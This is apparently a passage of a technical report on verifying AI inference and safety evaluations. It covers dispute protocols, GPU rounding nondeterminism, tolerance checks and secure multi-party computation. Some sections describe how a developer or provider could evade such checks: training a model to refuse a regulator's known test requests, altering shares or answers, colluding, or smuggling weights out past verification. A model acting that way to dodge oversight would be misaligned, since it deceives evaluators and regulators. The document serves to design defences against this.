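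If both do the work, each earns $20. If both skip it and submit the same agreed nonsense, each earns $30. But either could secretly do the work, win the other's deposit and earn $120, so skipping the work is risky even for a provider that expects the other to skip it too. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) turns this kind of reasoning into a general mechanism for two provers that care only about money, in which the referee's work grows only with the logarithm of the size of the computation. Such schemes assume that the two can't make a binding deal. If A and B belong to the same parent company, the $100 deposit stays within that company whichever of them wins it.

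### Checkers that stop checking

Many systems avoid paying for a full second run by publishing a result and giving others some time to object. But the better this deters cheating, the less checkers earn from exposing it. Suppose a check costs $10 and a checker who exposes a false result earns $1,000. Checking pays only if more than 1% of results are false. If cheating is rarer than that, sensible checkers stop, and cheating becomes safe.

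The most developed methods for settling disagreements come from blockchains, shared ledgers that compute so slowly and expensively that they have to act as referees that do little computation themselves. Arun and colleagues trace several blockchain systems, including TrueBit and Arbitrum, back to refereed delegation.

TrueBit, designed by Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner, plants errors for checkers to find. It occasionally instructs the party doing the computation to submit a wrong answer, without telling the checkers, and pays a jackpot to whoever finds it. If 2% of answers contain a planted error worth $1,000, a checker who spends $10 checking an answer earns $20 on average, even if nobody ever cheats. The system has to pay that $20 for each task, which is a lot if the task itself costs $10. The planted errors must also look like real ones, because if they are always crude, a checker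 can learn to look only for crude errors.

In an evaluation, the client could plant errors itself by changing a few grades before it passes the file to the auditor. If the auditor reports no errors, the client knows that the auditor didn't check those grades.

Arbitrum requires a deposit from any party that posts a result and from anyone who challenges it, and the loser of the dispute forfeits theirs. The less often results are checked, the larger the deposit must be. If a second provider reruns a random fifth of all jobs instead of every job, the average number of runs per job falls from two to 1.2, but by the deterrence rule for covert adversaries the deposit must then be at least four times what a provider could gain by cheating. A deposit that size is feasible for a $30 job but not for a safety score on which a billion-dollar product launch depends, so such a score should get a second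 run every time.

The simplest remedy is to pay checkers a regular fee whether or not they find errors. This again tempts them to skip the work, so the client still needs to plant errors to test whether they are doing the checks.

Deposits also don't stop an attacker who is willing to lose money to gain time. Suppose anyone may post a result, and an attacker posts 999 false ones against a single true one. If each dispute takes a day and the honest party must fight them one after another, confirming the true result takes 999 days. In a knockout tournament, where claims are paired off in each round, it takes ten. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) develops this idea for systems open to anyone. BoLD, which Alvarez and colleagues published in 2024 to replace Arbitrum's original dispute protocol, runs the disputes in parallel and lets any honest party defend the true result, which puts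 a fixed limit on the delay. Arun and colleagues suggest BoLD as a template for paying providers in AI disputes. A client that chooses three named providers needs it less, because an attacker can't post hundreds of results.

### Judging which of two models is better

Refereed delegation settles what a given program outputs, but clients often want to know which of two models is more accurate. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026; first appeared October 2025) extends the method to this question. A verifier can send inputs to both models but has no other information about them. It can also learn the correct answer for any input, but doing so is expensive. In the paper's example, the models predict how proteins interact, and finding the correct answer means making the proteins and imaging them. Two provers help the verifier. One is honest, but the verifier doesn't know which.

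Suppose two AI graders have each marked the same million answers, and a verifier wants to know which grader is more accurate. A panel of experts can determine the correct mark for any answer, at $500 per answer. The graders disagree on only ten answers, and grader 1 is wrong on two of these and grader 2 on the other eight. They make the same mistakes on the rest, so those mistakes don't affect which is better. A random sample of 1,000 answers has only a 1% chance of including any of the ten, so the verifier needs a way to sample from the ten without reading all million answers to find them.

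The verifier starts by asking one prover how many disagreements there are in total and in each half of the list. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false. The other prover points to that half, and the verifier asks for the counts in its two quarters. After about 20 rounds one answer is left, and the verifier looks at the two marks itself. The verifier repeats the process with the provers' roles swapped. Canetti and colleagues call this a certifiable sum. It uses the same search that finds the disputed step in a program, but applies it to a total.

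The verifier can now draw fair samples. It picks a random number from 1 to 10, say 4, and asks the provers for the fourth disagreement on the list. To check their reply, it uses another certifiable sum to confirm that exactly three disagreements come before it. It then asks both provers for the experts' marks on the sampled answers. If they report different marks for any answer, the verifier pays the panel to mark that one answer, learns who lied, and believes the other prover about all the rest, so it spends at most $500.

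The main theorem covers models that are either right or wrong on each input. For any ε above zero, the verifier picks a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one, except with a small failure probability that the verifier can choose in advance. With ε = 0.1, if the better model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the chosen one is wrong on at most 1.1%. The verifier needs the correct answer for only one input. Its running time and communication grow roughly with 1/ε² and with a polynomial in d, the number of bits that describe an input. To do as well with a single untrusted prover, it would need the correct answer for almost every possible input.

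When some errors are worse than others, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 3 + ε, so the verifier may pick a model up to about three times as bad as the better one. This makes it of limited use for comparing models of similar quality, though it will still reject a much worse model.

The provers do most of the computation, since in general they have to go through all 2^d possible d-bit inputs. For the million answers, d is about 20 and the work is easy. For 100-bit inputs, there are about 10^30 possibilities, and a request to a language model is usually longer than 100 bits. Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about hard problems, no general protocol with this guarantee can avoid exponential work, even if the provers can read the models' code. They give an efficient version for simple models that depend on only a few known bits of the input.

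A weaker guarantee, which allows a small fixed error η on top of the factor 1 + ε, takes much less work. The verifier draws about (1 + 1/ε²)/η random inputs, and the provers run both models on all of them and look up the correct answer for about 1 + 1/ε² of them. With ε = 0.1 and η = 1%, and ignoring constant factors, the provers run each model on 10,100 inputs and consult the experts on 101. The verifier still makes only one lookup. This version is practical for language models, but it can't distinguish two graders that differ on ten answers in a million.

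The theorem requires one prover to follow the protocol. Canetti and colleagues expect that two provers with opposed interests will often work as well, and note that one company already uses a refereed delegation protocol commercially with competing agents. Two rival developers, each arguing for its own model, would be natural provers. Their rivalry helps less if the verifier needs to know whether either model is safe enough to release, because the better model may still fail 12 requests in 100.

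## Making honest servers produce the same answer

Refereed delegation compares hashes, and a hash changes completely if one digit of the data changes. If providers A and B honestly run the developer's 100 requests on different GPUs, one of them could lose its deposit over a rounding difference.

Without precautions, this would happen often. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) replayed honest responses from four language models. Between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens changed, and 41% to 87% of responses contained at least one changed token. At those rates, 41 to 87 of the developer's 100 answers would fail a hash comparison even if nobody had cheated.

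### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually do AI calculations with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so they round after each operation. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 when added from the left and 0.6 when added from the right.

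Each entry in a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. A GPU computes this sum quickly by splitting it among many small processors and then combining their subtotals, so the grouping affects the last digits. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), which studies the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent documents, changed only the number of documents processed together and measured differences of up to about 0.0000001 with 32-bit numbers and 0.0001 with 16-bit numbers.

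A tiny rounding difference can lead a language model to a very different answer. The model scores every possible next token, and if the top two almost tie, a difference in the last digit can change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered one prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and produced 80 different answers. If the near-tie is between the first word of a refusal and the first word of a harmful answer, rounding could change the developer's count from 12 to 11.

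### What changes the order on an accelerator

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, looked for the causes by running models on several types of Nvidia GPU with unmodified software. Four conditions matter most:

- **Chip type.** The circuits that multiply matrices add products in groups of a fixed size. On an A100, for example, one circuit adds eight products to a running total at once. Other chip generations group them differently.
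- **Kernel.** A kernel is a GPU program for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Software libraries contain many versions and choose between them by fixed rules, which can change with an update. Moving between two versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%.
- **Batch size.** A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests influences which kernel it uses. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.
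- **How the operator splits the model.** If several GPUs share each multiplication, the number of GPUs changes the subtotals. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training–Inference Mismatch*, report that this can change the output even without random sampling. Giving each GPU its own layers has no such effect.

With these conditions fixed, Cankaya got identical results down to the last bit, even from different cards of the same type. The exceptions were a few models with weights compressed to small whole numbers. Their kernels used atomic additions, in which processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the result can change from run to run.

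In Cankaya's tests, results depended on the number of other requests in the batch but not on their content. *Signed but Steerable* describes a set-up where content does matter, because numbers are compressed to 8 bits on a scale that depends on everything in the batch. The other inputs changed results by up to 0.03. An operator with such a set-up would have to record whole batches to make its results repeatable.

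### Fixing the order

RepOps, the library that Arun and colleagues wrote for their dispute protocol, makes every GPU add in the same order. The entries of a matrix product don't depend on each other, so RepOps lets the GPU compute them in parallel and in any order. Within each entry, it adds the products one at a time in a fixed sequence. It also replaces functions such as exponentials and cosines, whose approximations vary between chips and libraries. Microsoft's earlier library *RepDL* also combines a fixed order with correct rounding, which always returns the representable number closest to the true value.

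Less parallel work makes the GPU slower. Arun and colleagues measured the extra time compared with standard software:

| Model and GPU | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B on an A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-1B on a T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-8B on an A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

A training run of Llama-1B that normally takes ten hours would take about 17 hours on the A100 and 47 on the T4, an older GPU with less memory. Training small models also slows down a lot, because their small matrices leave much of the GPU idle. Training DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, took more than four times as long on the 40 GB A100.

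The 2025 version of RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider. It was unsuitable for most large models, which operators usually run on many GPUs and with fewer bits per number. According to the current documentation from Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, the software produces identical results across different hardware and different ways of splitting a model. The documentation also describes new kernels for 8-bit attention and for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It warns that some results recorded with earlier versions may not reproduce with version 0.8.0, so two providers must agree on the version of RepOps as well as the model.

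Ortega, Decker and Boneville of Gensyn explain that the determinism settings in ordinary AI software help a user repeat a result on the same hardware, but not on a different type of GPU.

### Recording the rounding

An older method lets the GPUs add in any order and then removes the differences. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the party training the model calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's results to 32 bits. The GPUs' results differ only in the extra digits, so rounding usually makes them identical.

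Rounding may not give two parties the same answer if the result is close to a halfway point. Suppose they round to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU gives 2.4999 where the auditor's gives 2.5001. The trainer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

The auditor can't copy every rounding decision, though. If the trainer rounds 3.0001 down to 3, an auditor that has 2.9999 and copies that direction would round down to 2. The trainer therefore records a direction only when its number is far enough from the rounded value, and otherwise tells the auditor to round as usual.

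With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got exactly the same weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The main drawback was storage. Even after compression, the GPT-2 log took 20 MB per training step, or 160 GB for 8,000 steps, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded directions in each step.

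Arun and colleagues object that the differences aren't guaranteed to stay within the extra digits. The method also requires higher precision than the finished model needs, while developers save money by using lower precision. A dishonest trainer could record whichever directions suit it, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that so few values lie near a halfway point that this gives the trainer little control over the model.

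For a single output, the verifier doesn't need a log. *Signed but Steerable* tests a guard band, in which the verifier accepts a different rounded value if its own result is close enough to a rounding boundary. This wouldn't be enough for training, because the two runs would continue from different numbers and diverge.

### Replaying the same conditions

Cankaya's approach leaves the provider's software alone and has it record what another party needs to repeat the run:

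1. the type of chip
2. the exact model weights, in the compressed form the provider uses
3. how the provider divided the model among GPUs
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
5. the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change, so the running record is often just one whole number per step, and the provider loses almost no speed. The verifier then repeats the run on the same type of chip and compares the results bit for bit.

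A verifier without that chip can imitate it in software. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces each rounding step of four Nvidia GPU types. For the exponential function alone, it uses a 4 GB table of the chip's output for every possible input. On parts of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, the emulator matched the GPUs exactly, including all 71 million intermediate values in one test of the attention layers. The emulator could help an inspector who doesn't trust the other side's hardware.

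Emulation is slow, but the verifier needs it only for random checks. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors would be enough, no matter how much computation the provider runs.

The rounding differences can also serve as evidence. If a provider reports a batch of eight requests but secretly included a ninth, the last digits of the other eight results will often show it, though some neighbouring batch sizes produce identical results.

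Cankaya tested only inference on Nvidia chips. Training uses atomic additions in more places than inference does. Alternatives exist, but a trainer has to choose them in advance. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, though several of them gave identical results in repeated runs on real GPUs.

Providers can remove the batch-size problem with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. Thinking Machines Lab published a set in 2025 that reduced throughput by about 20%, according to Cankaya. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building them into SGLang, a program for serving language models.

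DeepSeek uses batch-invariant kernels in its V4 models and reports minimal overhead. Attention was particularly difficult because servers often speed it up by dividing one long text among several processors on the chip, which changes the order of addition (*DeepSeek V4 Infra*, 2026). DeepSeek wrote a pair of kernels to replace this method. Zhang and colleagues' kernels also keep the output the same when the number of GPUs changes.

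Batch-invariant kernels don't make different chip types produce the same results. They also remove the evidence of a secret ninth request, because the other results no longer depend on the batch size. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results do depend on whatever the inspectors want to check.

### Accepting near matches

If providers can't use the same chips or software, a verifier can accept small differences and look for large ones. It then has to compare something other than hashes.

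Karvonen and colleagues compare tokens instead. A language model normally picks its next token partly at random. In a common method, the server adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed and model should nearly always pick the same token. In their tests, the verifier's token matched more than 98% of the time.

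When the choices differ, the verifier measures the gap between their totals. Suppose the provider returned "dog", and the verifier's totals are 9.31 for "cat" and 9.30 for "dog". Rounding can easily explain a gap of 0.01. If the total for "dog" is only 6.90, the provider probably used a different model or different settings. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens. It calculates each gap from the provider's preceding text, so an early difference doesn't affect later gaps. This also lets it process the whole answer at once, which is several times faster than generating it.

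Karvonen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. Within 300 tokens, the method could detect almost perfectly when a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect, because a slightly altered model still chooses the expected token more than 95% of the time. Compressing only the model's working memory of the text to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

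The method is weaker when honest providers use different GPUs, because the ordinary differences between GPUs hide small changes. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught a slight increase in the randomness setting when the provider and verifier had the same hardware, but missed it when they had different GPUs. An honest run of that model with a different serving program also deviated about as much as the 8-bit compression did. Somebody has to decide beforehand which of these differences are acceptable.

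For faster detection, the provider can also send fingerprints of the model's internal values. Both parties use the same random numbers to condense thousands of values into a few. Unlike hashes, these fingerprints are similar when the original values are similar. The verifier can use them to detect 4-bit compression after two tokens. But they show only that the right model processed the text. A provider could produce an answer some other way, run it through the model and send matching fingerprints, so the verifier needs the token check as well.

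Both checks require the model's weights. For a safety evaluation, the verifier should also score each answer separately. If the developer replaced 5 of 100 answers, the other 95 would dilute the evidence in an overall average.

### Disputes with a tolerance

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, apply a tolerance to the search for a disputed operation. Their protocol has four stages:

1. The model's owner runs sample inputs on several types of GPU, measures how far the results of each operation differ, and publishes limits three times as large as the biggest differences.
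2. A provider runs a job at normal speed and posts the result. Anyone who reruns the job and finds a difference above the limits can open a dispute, and the search leads to the first operation that exceeds them.
3. The referee calculates how much rounding could have changed that operation's result. If the provider's result is outside this range, the provider loses.
4. If the result is inside the range but above the published limits, a committee reruns the operation and decides by majority vote.

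The last stage requires most of the committee to be honest, so it loses the guarantee that one honest server is enough. Yao and colleagues need the committee because the calculated range is 100 to 1,000 times wider than the differences they measured between real GPUs. They tried to change the outputs of three models with alterations small enough to pass. Up to 2.4% of the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded when only the calculated range was used, and none succeeded with the measured limits.

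The protocol added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B. It raised no false alarms in tests on 1,000 honest inputs, but by the rule of thumb for random checks, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

### Small changes and repeated checks

Any tolerance lets a dishonest operator make some changes undetected. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated that their check on Qwen3-30B-A3B would leave less than 0.5% of the output's information usable for smuggling out the model's weights, which would slow the theft more than 200-fold. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) found that the slowdown falls to between 60-fold and 118-fold when an attacker chooses the inputs.

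False alarms also accumulate when a check runs continuously. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first token outside its limits. Over 250 responses, it falsely flagged an honest server at least 98% of the time.

Their remedy combines the evidence from many responses in a running score that starts at 1. An unusual mismatch raises the score and an ordinary response lowers it, by amounts chosen so that an honest server's score doesn't grow on average. The chance that an honest server's score ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Errors in measuring the normal mismatch rate are allowed to add another 1 in 200, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. This limit holds only while the model, the software and the mix of requests stay the same, so the operator must measure the normal rate again after any of them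 changes.

### Choosing between exact and approximate comparison

The choice depends on what a missed difference and a false accusation would cost. Exact comparison is better if

c × m × M > (1 − c) × a × F

Here c is the share of providers that cheat, m is the share of cheats that the approximate check misses and the exact check catches, and M is the harm from missing one. The extra share of honest providers that the exact check accuses is a, and F is the harm from a false accusation.

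Suppose 2% of providers cheat and a false accusation costs $1,000. On mixed hardware, an exact check catches every cheat but accuses 60% of honest providers, at an average cost of $588 per job. An approximate check accuses only 1% of honest providers but misses a tenth of the cheats. The approximate check is cheaper on average if a missed cheat costs less than about $289,000, and the exact check is cheaper above that. The approximate check costs about $110 per job if a missed cheat costs $50,000, and about $2,010 if it costs $1 million.

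Matching the hardware and recording the conditions brings *a* close to zero, which makes exact comparison better than allowing a tolerance at almost any stakes. Renting the same type of chip is worth the trouble for a safety score that five altered answers can change from 12 to 7. A customer who is only checking whether a cheap chat service has swapped its model can use a tolerance. If the stakes are high and the hardware can't match, a failed exact check should lead to a closer examination before anyone forfeits a deposit, because the examination lowers *F*.

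## Computing on a model or test set that no server may see

A second provider needs both the model and the questions to rerun an evaluation, and often neither owner will share them. In the earlier example of the regulator's 100 secret requests, the developer could train its model to refuse exactly those 100 if it saw them. The developer won't share its weights, because a competitor could copy them. The regulator and the developer still want a failure count they can both trust. A cryptographic proof such as FlashProve solves only half the problem, because the developer still runs the model and reads every request.

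Secure multi-party computation lets several servers run a program on secret shares without seeing the inputs. The developer splits every weight into two shares, the regulator does the same with its requests, and each server gets one share of each weight and request. The servers can then send their shares of the answers to the regulator, who combines and grades them. If the developer doesn't trust the regulator's grading, the servers must also grade on shares, which takes more computation.

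The developer can run server A and the regulator server B, so they don't need neutral operators. If one honest server is enough to protect privacy, each side only has to trust its own. The public doesn't have this assurance, because the developer and the regulator might collude.

### Adding and multiplying shared numbers

A language model turns text into lists of numbers. Most of its computation is multiplying these numbers by its weights and adding the results. Suppose one weight is 6 and the number it multiplies is 9. As in the earlier example with a straight line, the servers use the numbers 0 to 100 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

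| | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight (6) | 80 | 27 |
| Input (9) | 35 | 75 |

To add two secret numbers, each server adds its own shares, as in Prio, without exchanging any messages. A gets 115, which is 14 modulo 101, and B gets 102, which is 1. Their results add up to 15, the sum of 6 and 9.

Multiplication is harder because the full product includes terms such as A's 80 times B's 75, which neither server can compute alone. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. Before the run, the servers receive shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c. Neither server knows any of the three. Here they are 4, 5 and 20:

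| | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|
| a (4) | 50 | 55 |
| b (5) | 90 | 16 |
| c (20) | 11 | 9 |

The servers first subtract a from the weight and b from the input, share by share, and tell each other the results. A has 30 and 46, and B has 73 and 59. The totals are d = 2 and e = 4. The weight is therefore a + 2 and the input is b + 4, so their product is c + db + ea + de, the formula that Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, also use. Each server works out its part, and only A adds the last term:

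- A: 11 + 2 × 90 + 4 × 50 + 2 × 4 = 399, which leaves 96
- B: 9 + 2 × 16 + 4 × 55 = 261, which leaves 59

The two shares add up to 155, which leaves 54, or 6 times 9, after subtracting 101. Revealing d doesn't expose the weight, because a could have been any number from 0 to 100. But the servers must use a new triple for every multiplication. If they used the same a for two weights, the two values of d would reveal the difference between those weights.

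The servers can make the triples together with slower cryptography, or a dealer can hand them out, which adds another party to trust. The dealer knows that a is 4, so if either server tells it that d is 2, it can work out that the weight is 6. With two servers and a dealer, one honest party out of three is not enough to keep the weight secret.

### Why softmax costs more than matrix multiplication

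A transformer, the usual design for language models, also performs operations between its matrix multiplications that are hard to compute on shares. One is softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. For the scores 2 and 1, it raises the constant e to each, giving 7.39 and 2.72, and divides by the total to get 0.73 and 0.27. A server can't do this to its own share, because the exponentials of two shares don't add up to the exponential of the secret. Even finding the larger of two hidden numbers takes a separate protocol, because the size of a share doesn't reflect the size of the number it hides. For example, A's 80 and B's 27 are shares of a weight of 6.

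Matrix multiplications normally take up most of a model's running time. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a survey of 62 systems, finds that private inference instead spends most of its time sending data for other operations. With triples ready, servers can multiply whole matrices in a single exchange of messages, but softmax, GELU (which dampens negative numbers) and LayerNorm (which rescales a list by dividing it by a square root) each need several exchanges.

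Designers have found two main ways to reduce the overhead. One is to replace the difficult functions with approximations that use only addition and multiplication. Of the 62 systems, 40 approximate the model, 14 modify its design and only 7 compute it exactly. When a system approximates or modifies the model, an evaluation counts the failures of a slightly different model from the one the developer submitted.

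The other is function secret sharing, in which a dealer prepares keys for a function instead of a triple for a product. Suppose the servers need to check whether the hidden 9 is greater than 5. The dealer picks a random mask, say 30, gives the servers shares of it, and builds a pair of keys for testing whether a number minus 30 is greater than 5. The servers reveal only the masked number, 39. Each applies its key to 39 and gets a share of the answer. This takes one exchange of messages, but each key works only once. According to Xue and colleagues, one run of BERT-Base, a text classifier from 2018, on 128 tokens uses 17.1 GB of key material, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 uses 256 GB.

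### Catching a server that alters its shares

Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every server follows the protocol, though corrupt servers may pool what they see. Only four protect against servers that break the protocol, and the assumption is unclear for the other three. Assuming that every server follows the protocol doesn't suit an evaluation in which the developer runs a server, because the developer could lower the failure count by changing that server's share, as in the earlier examples.

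Tampering can also expose secrets. Suppose B's operator adds 1 to its part of e, so that the servers use 5 instead of 4. The product comes out as 60 instead of 54. Anyone who sees both results learns that the hidden weight is 6.

The remedy comes from SPDZ, a family of protocols that began in 2012. Every shared number gets an authentication tag, which is the number multiplied by a secret key. No server knows the key or the tag, only a share of each. If the key is 13, the tag for the product 54 is 13 × 54 = 702, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101.

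| | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|
| Key (13) | 70 | 44 |
| Product (54) | 96 | 59 |
| Tag (96) | 20 | 76 |

When the servers reveal the product, each one multiplies the announced result by its key share and subtracts that from its tag share. If the result is right, the two differences add up to 0 modulo 101. For 54, A gets 78 and B gets 23, which add up to 101, or 0 modulo 101.

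Suppose B announces 52 instead of 59, so the product appears to be 47. A's difference is 63 and B's is 28. They add up to 91 instead of 0, so A knows something is wrong. To hide the change, B would have to send 38 instead of 28, which it can't work out in advance without the key. Its chance of guessing right is 1 in 101. The design by Xue and colleagues uses numbers up to about 2.3 quintillion and three tags for each, which makes a lucky guess practically impossible. The servers must also commit to their differences before revealing them, or B could wait for A's 63 and reply with 38.

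The tags stay valid during the computation. For example, adding the tags of 6 and 9 gives the tag of 15. The numbers in the triples also have tags, so one honest server can detect a change made at any step.

It can't correct the error, however, because nobody else has a copy of B's share. With three or more servers, the sum of 91 doesn't show which one cheated. With two, A knows that B cheated but can't prove it to a third party, since B can accuse A in the same way. The run therefore stops without a result. This is called security with abort, and it carries the risk of selective reruns described earlier.

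### What private inference costs in 2026

The largest standard model run with full cryptographic protection by mid-2026 had 13 billion parameters, according to Das and colleagues. That record dates from 2024, and the largest public models have since passed a trillion parameters.

The table gives published figures for generating one token with models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. All three systems assume that the servers follow the protocol.

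| System | Servers | Privacy fails if | Time per token | Data exchanged per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two and a dealer | Any two of the three collude | 23 to 38 seconds, not counting key delivery | 12 to 19 GB, plus 255 to 419 GB of keys |
| PUMA | Three | Any two collude | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
| BumbleBee | Two | Both collude | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |

Only BumbleBee is an anytrust system. PUMA needs an honest majority, so if the developer and the regulator each ran a server, whoever ran the third could expose the weights by colluding with the regulator, or the requests by colluding with the developer. PUMA's speed comes partly from this weaker guarantee. The 164-second figure also excludes processing the prompt. *Puma*, by Dong, Lu and colleagues, reports just under five minutes for a first token.

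Suppose the model answers the regulator's 100 requests with 200 tokens each, one after another. At these speeds, the 20,000 tokens would take BumbleBee 193 days and PUMA 38 days. SIGMA would need a little over five days with a 7-billion-parameter model, but would also use about 5,000 terabytes of keys. These comparisons are rough. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results could be compared directly.

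They also estimated the time per token for a model with 70 billion parameters: about 2 minutes for SIGMA, 27 minutes for PUMA and 2.3 hours for BumbleBee. An ordinary computer with GPUs takes tens of milliseconds. The model is five times the size of the largest one measured, so only the order of magnitude of these estimates is reliable.

*PermLLM* (2024) reported a much faster speed, about 3 seconds per token for a 6-billion-parameter model, by shuffling hidden values before computing on them. That figure is best ignored, because Das and colleagues warn that researchers have since broken defences of this kind and, in one case, recovered a model's weights.

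Protection against malicious servers takes more time and data. Xue and colleagues report that one run of BERT-Base takes 18.8 seconds and 17.1 GB of prepared material without tags. With tags, they estimate 43.9 seconds and 37.6 GB, using a performance model. Recent systems have reduced this overhead. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) runs between two servers and cuts communication for BERT-Base by two thirds compared with its predecessor. In *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the data exchanged grows in proportion to the number of servers instead of its square, so adding operators requires less extra communication. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) ran *Mosformer*, a three-server system, on BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards.

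The method is already usable for small models. Many developers use a safety filter to decide whether to block a request to a chatbot, and the filter can be as small as BERT-large (about 340 million parameters). *FuseFSS* (2026) describes a two-server system that takes 3 seconds and 37 GB of keys to run BERT-large on 128 tokens. The regulator could test a filter of that size on all 100 requests in five minutes, once 3.7 TB of keys were in place. FuseFSS assumes that both servers follow the protocol, so it would hide the requests from a developer that follows the protocol, even if the developer tries to learn them, but it would not guarantee a correct score if the developer cheated.

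The problem is also far easier if only one side has a secret. When the weights are public, the regulator can use the method in *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026). The regulator's trusted machine adds a random mask to each list of numbers and sends the masked list to a rented GPU, which multiplies it by the weights. The trusted machine then subtracts the mask's effect from the result, checks the multiplication and does the nonlinear steps itself. For a 72-billion-parameter model, this took the trusted machine 19 to 27 milliseconds per token, not counting the time spent preparing masks beforehand. The trusted machine has to be a GPU with a fast connection to the rented one.

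### Letting outsiders check the result

The operator of an honest server can use the tags to check the result. A journalist who reads that the developer's model failed 7 of 100 requests has no server, so they can't tell whether the developer and the regulator agreed to report a false number.

*Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) adds commitments that anyone can check. The client, who supplies the inputs, publishes a commitment to every share. Anyone can add these commitments together, for example combining a commitment to 6 with a commitment to 9 to get a commitment to 15, without learning any of the three numbers. The servers post their messages on a public board. An outsider repeats the computation on the commitments and checks the servers' final shares against the result.

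This check doesn't rely on any server being honest. If all the servers are corrupt, they can pool their shares and read the secrets, or refuse to publish a result, but they can't make an outsider who checks the board accept a false result. The check depends, however, on how the inputs were prepared. Wang and colleagues assume that the client is honest and that the helpers who prepare the triples follow the protocol. In an evaluation, one of the clients is the developer, whose honesty is in question.

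The commitments also show which server cheated. Each server holds encrypted copies of everyone's shares, and a third party holds the decryption keys. When the third party confirms that a server has cheated, it releases that server's key so the others can recover the missing share and continue without the server. This works with up to n − 2 corrupt servers. The protocol stops before n − 1 shares become public, because the last server could then add its own share and read the input.

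The third party holds the key to every share, so together with any one server it could read everything. Wang and colleagues' claim that one honest server is enough for privacy is therefore true only if the third party doesn't collude with the other servers.

In a test with three servers and a small neural network, the protocol took 0.227 seconds per input, about 65 times as long as SPDZ. When a server cheated, recovering its share and finishing with the other two took 0.211 seconds, no longer than an honest run.

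A second test used a linear model that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. The servers computed only the weighted sum, and the client applied the final nonlinear step. Accuracy was 88.33%, the same as without encryption. With all the servers in one data centre, each result took 0.077 seconds and 6.75 MB of data, compared with about 0.005 seconds and 0.31 MB for SPDZ-style protocols. With the servers in three US regions, the new protocol was faster, at 0.11 seconds against 0.42, because it processes inputs in batches and so waits for the network less often per input. Wang and colleagues did not report how long an outsider's check takes. Scaling this to a language model would mean adding public commitments on top of private inference, which already takes minutes per token.

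### One enclave instead of two servers

A trusted execution environment (TEE) offers a much faster way to keep both secrets. The *Attestable Audits* prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built in 2025 runs in an enclave, an isolated virtual machine on Amazon's cloud:

1. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and attests to the public one. The developer and the regulator check that the attestation names the agreed program.
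2. The developer encrypts its weights with the enclave's key and uploads them. The regulator does the same with its requests and grading code.
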